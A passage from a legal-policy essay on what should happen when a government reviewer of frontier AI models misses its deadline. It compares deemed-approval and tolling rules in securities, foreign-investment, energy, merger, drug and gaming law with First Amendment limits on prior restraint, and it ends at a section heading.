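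To stop a reviewer from asking for endless repairs, the statute could let only the developer decide whether to submit a new checkpoint, and require the reviewer to list every weakness it knows of when it asks for a repair. A log of each request and each new fingerprint would show whether the reviewer was adding demands one by one.

### Proving that the reviewer decided in time

On the last day of a review, both sides need to know whether a decision exists. The D.C. Circuit faced this question in *Gundersen Lutheran Medical Center, Inc. v. Kathleen Sebelius* (2011). Under the Medicare Act, a clinic's request for a higher dialysis payment counted as approved unless the government disapproved it within 60 working days. Gundersen applied on 2 July 2001, so the deadline was 25 September, 85 calendar days later. A drafter should therefore specify which kind of day counts. On 21 September the government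 sent a written refusal to the insurance company that handled its claims. Gundersen learned of it on 1 October.

The court ruled for the government. Because silence meant approval, the government had to prove that it had disapproved in time, and an official's private thoughts or a remark inside the agency would not have been enough. But the statute did not require the government to notify the applicant, so the letter to the insurer was enough.

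The D.C. Circuit's *Loma Linda University Kidney Center v. Azar* (2018) went further. The deadline was 24 November 2000. The refusals were dated 15 November, but the insurer stamped them as received on 27 November. Although nothing showed that they had left the agency by the deadline, the court accepted the date on the letters because it presumed that official records are accurate and the clinics had no evidence of backdating. The court contrasted this with another Medicare provision, under which the government must mail its decision within 45 days.

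Both rulings interpret the same statute, and *Gundersen* relied partly on a doctrine of deference to agencies that the Supreme Court abandoned in 2024, so a court interpreting a new AI law might decide differently. But if it followed these cases, a developer could release a model on 1 April after hearing nothing and then receive a refusal dated 30 March.

An AI statute should therefore count a decision only once the reviewer has posted it, signed and in writing, to an official register the developer can see. The register would record the time of posting, and the statute would specify the hour and time zone of the deadline. Posting should be enough even if the developer hasn't read the decision, because otherwise a developer could avoid a refusal by ignoring its email. The time to appeal should also run from posting. In the Medicare cases it ran from the date of the decision, so an applicant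 whose letter arrived late could have less than the full 180 days to appeal.

Under default-block, the burden of proof shifts to the developer, which has to show that an approval exists. An approval that an official has drafted but not sent does not help it. The same register would protect both the developer and the government.

The statute must also define what counts as a decision. Section 401 requires a state to "act", and authorities have read that word differently. FERC accepts only a grant, a grant with conditions, a denial or an express waiver. But Edwards cites a Fourth Circuit opinion that found a state had not been idle when its staff had frequently met with and written to the applicant. On that reasoning, a reviewer that asked two questions in the first week and then stopped communicating might argue that it had met the deadline. "Decide" is a safer word than "act", especially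 if the statute lists the permitted outcomes.

Even with a clear definition, a reviewer can gain time by refusing at the last minute, a tactic that Barr alleged and Cambridge used. The statute could require every refusal to identify a failed test or a missing checklist item, and could limit the next review to that problem unless the developer changes the model. A reviewer could still invent a reason, but it would gain much less time. If many models fail on day 30 and then pass unchanged a few weeks later, the refusals were probably a way to extend the deadline.

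## When the reviewer cannot act: shutdowns, tied votes and missing staff

Reviewers use those tactics when they could decide but would rather not. Sometimes nobody can decide. Congress may fail to fund the agency, a commission may split evenly, or the official who must sign the decision may have resigned.

A lapse rule should treat cases where the reviewer cannot act separately from ordinary delays. Staff who may not work during a shutdown can't hurry to meet a deadline, so a default-proceed rule loses the review without making them work any faster. The lack of objections isn't evidence that the model is safe either, because nobody was there to object.

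Suppose a developer had submitted a model on 15 September 2025 under a 30-day hold. Federal funding lapsed on 1 October and returned on 12 November. If the clock had kept running, as it does under securities law, the developer could have released the model on 15 October, after about two weeks of review. If the clock had stopped with 14 days left, as it does under foreign-investment law, the deadline would have moved to 26 November, 72 days after submission.

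### Share sales while the SEC was closed

The 20-day waiting period for share registrations keeps running when the SEC has no staff to review them. In the shutdown that began on 22 December 2018, a few companies tried to use it. Gossamer Bio, a drug developer, had filed for its initial public offering (IPO) one day before the funding ran out. On 23 January it removed its delaying amendment and fixed a price of $16 a share, which put its effective date at 12 February (Dunshee, *First IPO Without Delaying Amendment?*, 2019). New Fortress Energy followed on 25 January at $15 a share, after aiming for $17 to $19 (Renaissance Capital, *US IPO Weekly Recap*, 2019).

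The shutdown ended that afternoon. BioSpace's *Gossamer Bio Goes With Conventional IPO Pathway... Again* (2019) reported that by 30 January Gossamer had restored the delaying amendment and asked the SEC for a quick approval. The company evidently preferred a fast review to waiting less than two weeks for its registration to take effect automatically.

Three lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb later found 23 registration statements from that shutdown with the automatic-effectiveness wording, and knew of none that had taken effect that way (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, 2025, *Taking the Plunge*). This seems to conflict with Securities Law Blog (2019), where Laura Anthony wrote in January that several companies had "opted to proceed" without SEC review on follow-on offerings, in which a listed company sells more shares.

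The two accounts are probably compatible. Anthony described a choice but named no company that had completed a sale, and a company could have made that choice in January and reversed it when the SEC reopened. Ervine (2025) recalls in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)* that most companies did reverse it, and knew of no IPO that priced during that shutdown. A few follow-on offerings may still have gone through. A statement filed in the first days of January would have reached its twentieth day before the SEC reopened. Cleary's count for 2025 covered only two types of form, so a similar search of the earlier period could have missed offerings registered on other forms.

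### Why more companies used the 20 days in 2025

The next long shutdown lasted 43 days, and the SEC furloughed about 90% of its staff. At first, companies that relied on the 20 days still had to fix their price in advance. Cooley's *How Navan’s IPO Stayed the Course* (2025) describes how the law firm, its client Navan and others raised their difficulties with the SEC in early October.

On 9 October the SEC's staff announced that they would not recommend enforcement against a company that left out its price during the shutdown and let its statement take effect automatically. Ervine's *Corp Fin's Updated Shutdown Guidance* (2025) explains that a company could therefore advertise a price range, wait out the 20 days, and set the actual price at the end. The pricing rule itself did not change, so omitting the price was still a breach.

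MapLight Therapeutics, a biotech company, had filed with an exact price on 6 October, three days too early to benefit, and its statement took effect on 26 October. Romanek guessed in *Historic IPO(s) Price During Government Shutdown* that nothing similar had happened since the 1930s, before delaying amendments existed. Navan, which sells software for business travel, filed with a price range on 10 October and raised about $923 million at the end of the month.

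Between 1 October and 6 November, Wang and colleagues counted 132 filings with the automatic wording:

| Type of filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Resale of shares by existing investors | 51 |
| Ordinary IPOs | 30 |
| IPOs of shell companies formed to buy another business | 20 |
| Follow-on offerings | 10 |
| Direct listings | 2 |
| Other transactions | 19 |

Several of the IPOs had closed and begun trading by the time the lawyers published their count.

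Companies had used the wording more than five times as often per day as in 2018–19. Relying on the reviewer's silence became more attractive once it allowed flexible pricing, which fits the earlier explanation of why companies normally give up their 20-day right. But the pricing relief can't account for the whole increase. It probably mattered little for resale filings, the largest group, and a longer shutdown gave every company more reason to stop waiting.

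Even so, the vast majority of filers kept the delaying amendment. Unilever postponed the spin-off of its Magnum ice cream business, citing the halt in reviews, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s ‘Make IPOs Great Again’ Plan Hits Shutdown Stumbling Block*. Most of the companies that went ahead with IPOs had made a lot of progress with the SEC before funding ran out. About 73% of the 132 filings were amendments to earlier ones. Eddie Best, a lawyer quoted by Insurance Journal (2025), thought there was "a real risk" for any company with more than a few SEC comments outstanding.

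The stock exchanges acted as a second check. In January 2019 Nasdaq would list a company that had substantially cleared its SEC comments if its lawyers and auditor confirmed that the rest had been dealt with. It refused companies that had first filed during the shutdown. So the shutdown deprived these companies of a final approval, but investors in the larger deals still benefited from most of a review.

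### When the SEC reopened

The SEC's October guidance had warned that it might ask companies to restore the delaying amendment. On 13 November, a day after the shutdown ended, the staff told companies that they did not need to. Lynn's *Corp Fin Issues Timely Post-Shutdown Guidance* (2025) adds that the pricing relief continued for statements filed during the shutdown, and that a company could still ask for an earlier date if it restored the amendment first. The staff reminded everyone that they remained liable for false statements.

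According to Winston & Strawn's *Back in Business* (2025), companies that had waited joined a queue of more than 900 registration statements filed during the shutdown, and the staff took the filings in the order they arrived. One lawyer told Bloomberg that most pending IPOs would slip into 2026.

The companies that hadn't waited did poorly at first. By 21 November, Navan, MapLight and the aircraft maker Beta Technologies were all trading below their IPO prices. In December Navan reported a 39% jump in quarterly marketing costs and the departure of its finance chief. Its shares later fell as low as $9.20, 63% below the IPO price of $25, according to Glancy Law's *Navan Inc*. Investors have sued, alleging that the registration statement was misleading.

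This is weak evidence that the missing approval did any harm. The whole market for new shares was falling that November, and the average return on 2025 IPOs dropped from over 20% to 6.1% in a week. Glancy Law represents investors in such suits, and its claims are allegations rather than findings. Navan had also worked with its SEC reviewers to clear their comments before the shutdown, so it isn't obvious what the SEC would have caught before a final sign-off. Three companies are too few to compare with those that waited.

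A frontier AI statute could copy the conditions that made these sales tolerable. It could let the review clock run during a shutdown only for models that the reviewer had finished testing before funding lapsed, with no unresolved concerns recorded. Without that condition, a developer with a troubling model would have good reason to submit it in mid-September, just before a possible shutdown, because everyone knows months ahead when federal funding is due to expire.

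### Foreign investment: a clock that stops

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies chaired by the Treasury, reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. Its purpose is closer than the SEC's to that of a frontier model review. Mondaq's *The New Reality* explains that a 2018 statute stops CFIUS's deadlines when funding lapses. HSF Kramer's *Current funding lapse injects timing uncertainty to acquisitions/investments subject to CFIUS jurisdiction* (2025) quotes the regulation, which says that any deadline for the committee's reviews "shall be tolled during a lapse in appropriations".

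The committee first used the provision in the 2018–19 shutdown. Skadden's *CFIUS During the Shutdown* (2019) traces the provision to time pressure from earlier shutdowns, and notes that the clock kept running on cases filed under the old law. Practitioners expected that some companies would have to extend their deals' expiration dates, according to Reorg's *Government Shutdown, FIRRMA Put Deals Before CFIUS in Uncharted Territory*.

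The longest stoppage came in 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security went without funding from 14 February to 30 April. Homeland Security is only one of the agencies on the committee, but the lapse paused the deadlines for all cases for 76 days. Freshfields' *CFIUS Review Resumes Following DHS Funding* (2026) explains how to calculate the new dates. A case with 15 days left on 14 February was due on 15 May, 15 days after 30 April.

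The effect on applicants depended on how far their cases had progressed. The committee kept analysing cases it had already accepted and cleared some of them. It accepted no new filings, so reviews for companies that filed during the lapse did not start. When funding returned, the committee had ten business days to start many of those reviews or send comments on the filings. Mitchell and Dumbacher (2026), in *CFIUS Un-Tolled*, noted that the committee could use comments to stagger the start of reviews. They expected the effects to last longest for companies that had not yet filed, because those companies would be at the back of the queue, with delays continuing through the summer.

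Cases that were close to their deadline in February also risked further delay, because the committee had only a few days left to finish them once the clock restarted. Mitchell and Dumbacher expected the committee to push more cases into a second 45-day stage or ask companies to withdraw and refile, so a 76-day stop can delay an applicant by much more than 76 days.

The provision also favours the government in a smaller way. It stops only the committee's deadlines, so companies still had to answer the committee's questions on time, as Freshfields warned clients during the lapse. Because staff kept working on accepted cases, the committee got up to 76 days of review that did not count towards its limit. An AI statute could prevent this by counting any day on which reviewers test the model, since access logs would record those days.

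A 76-day delay makes blocking much harder to justify. In the earlier break-even test, setting T to 76 and leaving the other illustrative values unchanged raises the harm a dangerous model would have to do for blocking to break even from $14.3 billion to about $54 billion. But a shutdown can also raise q, the chance that more review would reveal a danger, because the reviewers may have barely started. If q were 90%, the figure would fall to about $30 billion. Pausing the deadline is therefore easier to defend for a model nobody has tested than for one whose tests were nearly done.

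The test also assumes that someone eventually carries out the review. Staff gather no evidence while the office is closed, so the pause only preserves the chance to gather some later. This is a reason to limit how long a funding lapse can pause the deadline.

### When commissioners split evenly

An agency can have no decision after a tied vote, even though its reviewers have read the file and reached their views. The best example is FERC, the federal energy regulator, which has five seats and can act with three members present, so a vacancy can leave it split two against two.

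Under section 205 of the Federal Power Act, a utility can change its rates by giving FERC 60 days' notice. The change takes effect unless FERC stops it. In *Public Citizen v. FERC* (2016), opponents challenged a rate that had taken effect because four commissioners deadlocked. The D.C. Circuit held that it had no power to hear the case because FERC's notice describing the deadlock was not an order, and the statute did not require FERC to act on the filing. The judges acknowledged that this might be unfair and left it to Congress to fix.

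Under a law Congress passed in 2018, if the 60 days expire because FERC's commissioners are tied two to two, or because too few are in office to vote, its failure to act counts as an order accepting the change. Opponents can therefore ask FERC to reconsider and then go to court. Each commissioner must also explain their views in writing on the record.

The first test came from PJM, which runs the electricity grid for about 50 million people in 13 states and the District of Columbia. PJM holds auctions in which power plants bid to be paid for promising to supply electricity three years later. In 2019 FERC had ordered it, by two votes to one, to apply a price floor to most state-subsidized plants. On 30 July 2021 PJM filed a much narrower rule. The four sitting commissioners split evenly, and the rule took effect at the end of September.

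In *PJM Power Providers Group v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2023), the Third Circuit reviewed the commission's inaction after a tied vote as it would an ordinary commission order, looking for the reasons in the commissioners' statements. The two commissioners who supported the rule had written 86 pages, and the court found their reasoning adequate. Power producers had argued that a deadlocked commission has no reasons, so its inaction is always arbitrary and unlawful. The court rejected this because any opponent could then overturn any rate change by suing after a tie. It also refused two states' request to decide afresh whether the rule was reasonable.

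At oral argument, the judges suggested that the 2018 law might be unconstitutional, according to Law360's *PJM Power Providers Group v. FERC* (2023). In their ruling, they saw no serious problem with a tie, since two commissioners can also form a majority when only three are sitting. They left open whether silence could count as an order when FERC lacks a quorum and a single commissioner's views might prevail. An AI board with most of its seats empty would face the same question.

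The 2018 law requires an explanation when the regulator fails to act, and a frontier AI statute could do the same whether a tied vote releases the model or blocks it. People harmed by a release would then have stated reasons to challenge, and a developer whose model was blocked could immediately appeal against the reasons for refusal.

Court review is a poor safeguard against a wrongful release, though. The Third Circuit ruled more than two years after PJM's rule took effect, and under the Federal Power Act a lawsuit doesn't automatically suspend a rate. That delay is tolerable for an auction rule, which FERC can change again, but a court ruling can't undo the release of open weights.

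Releasing a model after a tied vote would also be harder to justify than releasing one after a shutdown, because half the people who examined it would have declined to clear it. More time is unlikely to change their minds. Congress can avoid most of this problem by giving the decision to one official. If it prefers a board, the statute should state whether release needs a majority in favour or refusal needs a majority against, and who breaks a tie.

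### The federal AI testing office

The obvious candidate to review frontier models is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which already tests them. It is a small centre within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and was previously called the US AI Safety Institute and then the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

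NIST planned to cut its working staff from 3,426 to 1,183 during the October 2025 shutdown, according to Friedman's *Shutdown plans* (2025). Most of its research was due to stop. Axios' *What the government shutdown means for tech* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department's plan allowed "certain activities" of NIST's AI centre to continue if they had funding from outside the annual budget. The plan did not specify which activities, so it doesn't show whether model testing continued. Biometric Update's *Biometrics, identity services caught in crossfire of Washington funding stalemate* reported that NIST's evaluations of face recognition software, a comparable kind of testing, went offline.

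The administration also laid off hundreds of Commerce employees during the shutdown, though a judge temporarily blocked the firings. Fewer than 40 of them were at NIST, and they worked on manufacturing and business-performance programmes, not AI testing, according to Axios' *AI+ Government* (2025). The AI centre had already lost many of its staff earlier that year. NIST as a whole lost more than 700 jobs between the start of 2025 and early 2026, CyberScoop's *NIST officials detail impact of staff cuts on encryption and other priorities* (2026) reported.

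Since then, the centre's troubles have mostly involved turnover among its senior staff rather than shutdowns. In April 2026 its director lost the job within days of being hired. His or her successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the head of NIST took over supervision, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

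By November the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, put the centre's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Meanwhile, the centre has also taken on testing unreleased models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI under agreements that NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced.

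A funding lapse should stop the review clock for an office like this, but only up to a limit. If the clock kept running, a six-week shutdown could free a developer to release a model that a handful of officials had barely examined. If it could stop indefinitely, Congress could impose a moratorium on new models by failing to pass a budget. A limit of 30 days, for example, would have covered most of the 2025 shutdown. If the office were still closed after that, vetted customers could get access to a model on the developer's own servers while public release waited. Open weights would stay on hold until someone had tested them.

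A staff shortage should not pause the review period. Unlike a funding lapse, which starts and ends on public dates that neither side can dispute, a shortage can last for years. An administration that wanted to delay a particular model could also create one by moving the testers to other work. The statute should name who signs decisions when the director's post is empty. A deadline missed because of understaffing can then have the same consequence as any other missed deadline.

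Keeping the reviewers at work would be better still. The FDA planned to retain 86% of its employees in the 2025 shutdown and to continue the work that company fees pay for, according to *Day 7 of the Government Shutdown*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. Fees alone are not enough. EPA can spend its pesticide fees without permission in the annual budget, but not its chemical review fees, which were not part of its shutdown plan. CFIUS also collects fees, yet Freshfields expected few if any approvals during the 2025 shutdown because some of the agencies involved would not be fully staffed.

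An AI statute would therefore have to let the office spend its fees during a funding lapse and make decisions without waiting for an agency that is closed. A fee of $1 million on each of ten models a year would match the centre's current budget, and would be small for a developer compared with the cost of a 76-day stop.

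## What a silent approval permits and how it can be withdrawn

Under a default-proceed rule, some models will reach the public before anyone has finished reviewing them. The danger depends largely on what the reviewer can do afterwards. If it can keep testing and have the model withdrawn, a missed deadline exposes people to the model's risks only until the reviewer acts. In the break-even test, these powers raise r, the share of harm that withdrawal can prevent. If the reviewer loses its powers at the deadline, as a county does under the Virginia statute, it can't even order the developer to switch off a model on the developer's own servers.

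### Stopping a sale or a trial that has already begun

The SEC can issue a stop order to suspend a share registration that took effect because 20 days had passed. The securities provisions in the U.S. Code's *Commerce and Trade* title allow this "at any time" if the registration statement misstates a material fact or omits one that it needed to include. The SEC must first notify the company and offer it a hearing within 15 days. The suspension ends when the SEC declares that the company has corrected the registration statement.

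To decide whether a stop order is justified, the SEC can also examine the company's books, question people under oath and demand a balance sheet certified by an accountant. It can issue a stop order solely because the company obstructs the examination. This penalty is especially useful after a lapse, because a company that is already free to sell has little other reason to answer the regulator's questions.

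But the SEC has to find something wrong with the document. An AI statute with the same requirement would let the reviewer suspend a model if its developer had lied about its safety tests, but not if the developer had been honest and the model later turned out to be dangerous.

The FDA has a broader power over drug trials. It can impose a clinical hold on an ongoing trial for the same reasons as on a proposed one, according to its *IND Application Procedures*. For a first-phase trial, these include an unreasonable and significant risk to participants, unqualified investigators, and too little information to assess the risks. In later phases, the FDA can also impose a hold if the trial's design clearly can't meet its stated aims. An older FDA handbook, *Clinical Hold Decision*, lists new safety reports and changes to the trial's plan as examples of what can lead to a hold.

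The FDA can stop a trial because information is missing, without first proving that the drug is dangerous. A sponsor that began on day 31 after hearing nothing therefore gains no advantage in a later dispute about safety. But under the securities test, the regulator has to prove its case once the sale is under way.

The FDA can also act quickly, because it can order a hold by telephone and send written reasons up to 30 days later. It normally tries to settle the problem with the sponsor first, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. Once the hold is ordered, the trial must stop recruiting, and patients already taking the drug are expected to stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

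To restart a trial that the FDA has put on hold, the sponsor must answer every problem the agency identified. The FDA has 30 days to review a complete answer, but the sponsor must wait for permission even if the review takes longer. A new trial, by contrast, can start if the FDA doesn't respond in time. Any statute that lets a reviewer suspend a model therefore needs a separate rule for what happens to the suspension if the reviewer misses a deadline.

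### Mergers: permission to close without immunity

Under the merger provisions of the U.S. Code, the authorities' failure to act during the waiting period "shall not bar any proceeding or any action" against the deal at any time. The authorities also keep their powers to demand documents and testimony, but they normally have to win a legal case before they can force the companies to separate.

For decades this risk was mostly theoretical. *New FTC leadership continues to flex their muscles*, a 2021 note by the law firm Proskauer, counts about 60,000 merger filings over 40 years. Over those years, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal competition authorities, challenged only one reportable deal after letting it close at the end of the waiting period.

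In August 2021 the FTC announced that a surge in merger filings had left it unable to investigate every deal on time. It had started sending companies a standard letter when their waiting period ran out, warning that its investigation remained open and that they would close the deal "at their own risk".

Wilson (2021), in *Statement of Commissioner Christine S. Wilson*, objected that the FTC was breaking a bargain set by Congress, under which companies accepted the expense of reporting their deals and waiting, and could then expect to be left alone. Wilson also doubted that the surge in reported deals explained the problem, since companies had reported an average of 273 a month over the previous year, compared with 359 a month in the late 1990s.

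The FTC sent at least 204 of these letters between June 2021 and July 2022, according to *Pfizer, Thermo Fisher among 200 companies warned by FTC over acquisitions*, an April 2024 Bloomberg story in The Day. That was about 2.6% of the filings it received, more than three times the share that led to in-depth investigations. Pfizer got a letter about its $6.7 billion purchase of Arena Pharmaceuticals and announced two days later that the deal had closed.

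By the time of the story, the FTC had not tried to break up any merger whose parties it had warned. According to Republican congressional staff, FTC managers testified that investigations did not continue after the letters went out. A person familiar with the process told Bloomberg that the agency was sending fewer letters than in 2021.

The FTC had the legal power to return to these deals but apparently lacked the time. An AI reviewer could easily have the same problem, which is another reason to set a second deadline for overdue reviews.

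Late challenges can also fail because circumstances have changed. The FTC cleared Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014, as the law firm Baker Botts recounts. In December 2020 it sued the company, now called Meta, alleging that the two deals had helped it maintain a monopoly. A judge ruled for Meta in November 2025 because the FTC had failed to prove that Meta still had a monopoly, whatever its position when it bought the two companies, according to Sullivan & Cromwell, another law firm. The judge found that Meta now competed with TikTok. The FTC said in January 2026 that it would appeal, according to McDermott's *US antitrust M&A activity*.

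That lawsuit took almost five years to reach a judgment. A frontier model would probably be obsolete by then, and rivals might offer the same dangerous abilities. A reviewer that had to sue to withdraw a model would almost always be too late.

### Foreign investment: only a clearance protects the buyer

A foreign company that buys an American business can be secure against a later order to sell it only if it has an express decision. The regulation that FindLaw reproduces lets the President use his powers, including the power to order a sale, on deals proposed as long ago as August 1988. Under the parallel rule for real estate in the Code of Federal Regulations, those powers end if CFIUS tells the parties in writing that the deal is outside its authority or that it has concluded all action, or if the President announces a decision not to intervene.

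Some buyers must file with CFIUS before they can close a deal. Under another provision of the Code of Federal Regulations, they may close once CFIUS tells them in writing either that it has concluded all action or that it can't complete action on their declaration, a shorter type of filing. Only a letter saying that CFIUS has concluded all action also protects the buyer after closing. Under the Code's rules on reopening, even that protection can fail if a party gave the committee false or misleading material information.

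A cautious buyer will therefore wait for clearance even when the law would let it close the deal. Copying this rule for frontier AI would weaken the deadline, just as companies give up their 20 days under securities law to get flexible pricing. But a silent approval shouldn't protect a developer from a reopened review, because nobody has finished the work that would justify that protection.

The statute could give a cleared developer only slightly more protection than one approved by silence. People discover new abilities in models after release, so even clearance shouldn't permanently rule out suspension. It could rule out only suspensions based on facts the reviewer already knew. Few developers would postpone a launch for such narrow protection.

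The statute should also stop developers from presenting silence as an endorsement. Under the U.S. Code's *Unlawful representations* section, an effective registration does not mean that the SEC has approved the shares or found the registration statement accurate, and it is illegal to tell a buyer otherwise. The same ban would suit AI, since a hospital choosing a model might care a great deal whether a government reviewer had cleared it or run out of time.

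### Gaming compacts: approval only so far as the law allows

The law on tribal casinos gives silence a more limited effect. Before a Native American tribe can offer casino games, it usually needs an agreement with the state, called a compact, which the Secretary of the Interior has 45 days to review. According to a court opinion published by the National Indian Law Library (2018), the Secretary's delegate can approve the compact, disapprove it, or take no action. If the delegate takes no action, the compact counts as approved only to the extent that it complies with the gaming statute.

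Sometimes the silence is an accident. *Tribes seek stronger response from Trump* (2017), a news report on a dispute in Connecticut, reports that officials once missed the deadline on four significant California compacts because someone had misplaced them in Washington.

More often, the silence seems to have been deliberate. Washburn (2018), in *Agency Pragmatism in Addressing Law's Failure*, found that since 1996 the Secretary had let more than 75 compacts take effect through silence while sending letters with legal objections to parts of them. In 1996 the Supreme Court struck down part of the gaming statute, leaving tribes unable to sue a state that refused to negotiate in good faith.

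After that ruling, both formal decisions had serious drawbacks. If the Secretary rejected a compact with an unlawful term, the tribe might have no way to make the state offer a better one. Approving the compact would have meant endorsing the term. By staying silent, the Secretary let the casino open and left the disputed term for a court to decide. The letters also had some lasting value, because until Interior wrote a new rule in 2024, its letters to tribes and states were the only place it set out the factors it considered (Department of the Interior, *Class III Tribal State Gaming Compacts*, 2024).

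This practice weakens one argument for default-proceed, that a reviewer who found something alarming would object before the deadline. Interior's officials found problems, wrote them down and still let the deadline pass. An agency reviewing AI models might do the same with a model it distrusted if refusing would anger the White House and approving would leave its director responsible for any disaster.

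A statute could treat a letter alleging serious danger as a refusal, but reviewers might then stop writing letters, and developers would lose a useful warning. It seems better to make a named official publish any unresolved concern on the day of the deadline, along with the list of finished tests. An AI statute should also specify whether a court can review the Secretary's inaction and how much weight the court should give to the letter, two questions that Washburn raises.

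Partial approval is harder to apply to a model than to a contract. A court can strike one term from a compact and let the casino keep operating, but nobody can remove a single dangerous ability from a released model as cleanly. If silence permitted a release only "to the extent that the model is safe", the developer would not know on day 31 whether it had permission.

The limits would work better if anyone could check them. Besides tying permission to one exact version, the statute could limit it to the safeguards and form of access that the developer described in its submission. A developer that later weakened a filter would then be releasing the model unlawfully, and the reviewer would not have to prove that the change was dangerous.

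The Connecticut dispute also shows the risk of requiring another official step after approval through silence. A compact that counts as approved this way still takes effect only when Interior publishes a notice. The tribes said that when they asked an official to publish theirs after the 45 days, he asked them for more information. If silence is meant to let an applicant proceed, its effect should not depend on further action by the office that failed to respond.

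### What a developer can take back

How much a suspension achieves depends on where the copies of the model are.

| Who uses the model | What a suspension stops | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Vetted testers, through the developer's servers | All further use | Outputs the testers saved |
| The public, through the developer's servers | All further use | Saved outputs, such as working attack code, and any models that others have trained on them |
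| Customers or cloud companies running copies on their own machines | Use by those who obey the order | Saved outputs and any copies that someone has kept or leaked |
| Anyone who downloads open weights | New downloads from the developer's own page | Every copy already made, including modified ones |

Withdrawing an approval never undoes harm that people have already suffered, so speed matters a great deal. Suppose a hosted model would do its harm evenly over 180 days, and testers discover the danger on day 40. If the reviewer orders a suspension by telephone that afternoon, it prevents about 78% of the harm. If it must first hold a hearing 15 days later, it prevents about 69%, and if it needs a lawsuit as long as the one against Meta, it prevents none.

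These figures are optimistic because the harm may come early. If criminals did half the damage in the first week, before anyone noticed, even the telephone order would prevent only about 40%.

Governments can get hosted models withdrawn, as happened to two of Anthropic's in June 2026, but customers may lose services they depend on. A reviewer might hesitate to suspend a model that thousands of businesses use, and would hesitate more the longer it had been on sale. Requiring the developer to keep its previous model available for a while would help by giving customers something to switch to.

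Drug law's recall duty would be hard to apply to open weights. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, if the FDA terminates an IND, the sponsor must end its trials and recall or otherwise dispose of all unused supplies of the drug. The sponsor knows which clinics have the drug, and the clinics can't make more of it. But a developer usually doesn't know who has downloaded its weights, and anyone who has them can make another copy at almost no expense.

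### What a law must add before silence can free a release

After the deadline, the developer should have to keep giving the reviewer access to both the released version of the model and the version without safeguards. It should also have to report serious misuse promptly. The reviewer should have to finish its tests by a second date, such as 30 days after the release. As in securities law, obstructing the review should itself be a ground for suspension.

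The reviewer also needs the power to suspend the model immediately, with a hearing afterwards. The grounds for suspension are difficult to write. If missing information were always enough, as it is for drug trials, a reviewer could miss the deadline on day 30 and suspend the model on day 31 because testing was unfinished. If the reviewer then ignored the developer's answer, the statute would in practice block release by default. But if the reviewer had to prove that the model was dangerous, it might have to leave the model on sale while it gathered evidence.

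A workable middle course would let the reviewer suspend a silent approval only for a specific reason, such as an alarming test result, a credible report of misuse, or information that the developer had withheld. The reviewer's own unfinished work would not count. The suspension could end after 14 days unless an official who had not signed the original order confirmed it in writing. That would give the reviewer time to investigate without letting it hold the model indefinitely by staying silent.

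Finally, the developer must remain able to recall the model. Before release, it should have to show that it can cut off every user within a few hours, including those who reach the model through a cloud company. It should not give customers copies to run on their own machines unless it can disable those copies too. It also needs strong security, because if someone steals a hosted model's weights and publishes them, the model becomes as hard to recall as one released with open weights.

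These duties can't make it possible to recall open weights. Continued testing might show defenders what to prepare for, but a suspension would stop only the developer and anyone else willing to obey it. A missed deadline should therefore permit only releases that the developer can still switch off, and publishing the same model's weights later should require a separate decision. Otherwise a developer could release a hosted model after a missed deadline and put its weights online the following week.

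## Whether US free-speech law allows silence to block a release

A rule that keeps a model unreleased until an official approves it might violate the First Amendment, which bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. American courts are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from publishing something instead of punishing them afterwards. Requiring a licence to publish is a standard example. If releasing a model counts as speech, the rule lets an official suppress that speech by doing nothing.

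### The film censor with no deadline

Maryland once required cinemas to get a licence from a board of censors for every film. A Baltimore exhibitor named Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it conceded that it would have licensed the film.

In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court reversed the conviction. Maryland's law gave the board no time limit. If the board refused a film, the exhibitor had to sue and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case that indicated how long this took, the first court ruling took four months and the final one six.

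The Court let states require advance submission, but only with three safeguards:

- The censor must, "within a specified brief period, either issue a license or go to court" to stop the film.
- Any restraint before the court rules must be as short as possible, and the court must rule promptly.
- The censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film.

The first safeguard is in effect a constitutional lapse rule. A censor who neither licenses a film nor sues cannot stop it from being shown. The rule is closer to the expiry of a merger waiting period than to deemed approval, because the state has granted no license and can still prosecute the exhibitor if the film is obscene.

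Because Maryland got the lapse rule wrong, the Court reversed Freedman's conviction and held the submission requirement itself invalid. It let Freedman raise the point even though he had never applied for a licence. A developer could likewise release a model without submitting it and challenge the AI statute in its defence. If the developer won, the government might lose the whole review, not just the hold. A court could save the statute by reading a short deadline into it, which *Freedman* permits, but a drafter shouldn't count on that.

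### How brief the period must be

In *Teitel Film v. Cusack* (1968), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Chicago's film ordinance allowed too much time, 50 to 57 days, before the city had to go to court. That period is much longer than a 30-day hold on a model but much shorter than the 90 days that EPA has for a new chemical. Testing a frontier model takes weeks, though, while a censor can watch a film in an afternoon, so a court might accept a longer period if the government showed that the tests needed it.

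If a government shutdown paused a 30-day review clock for 30 days, the hold would last 60 days, longer than Chicago's. The government would have trouble justifying the extra month by the difficulty of the tests, since nobody would have been running them then.

A deadline must also bind the officials who cause the delay. In *FW/PBS v. Dallas* (1990), the city's police chief had 30 days to approve a licence for a sexually oriented business, but could not do so until health and building inspectors, who had no deadline, had approved the premises. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *FW/PBS, Inc. v. City of Dallas* calls the 30-day limit illusory for that reason. An AI statute would have the same flaw if it gave the reviewer 30 days but also required a report from an intelligence agency that had no deadline.

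### Permits that do not depend on what someone says

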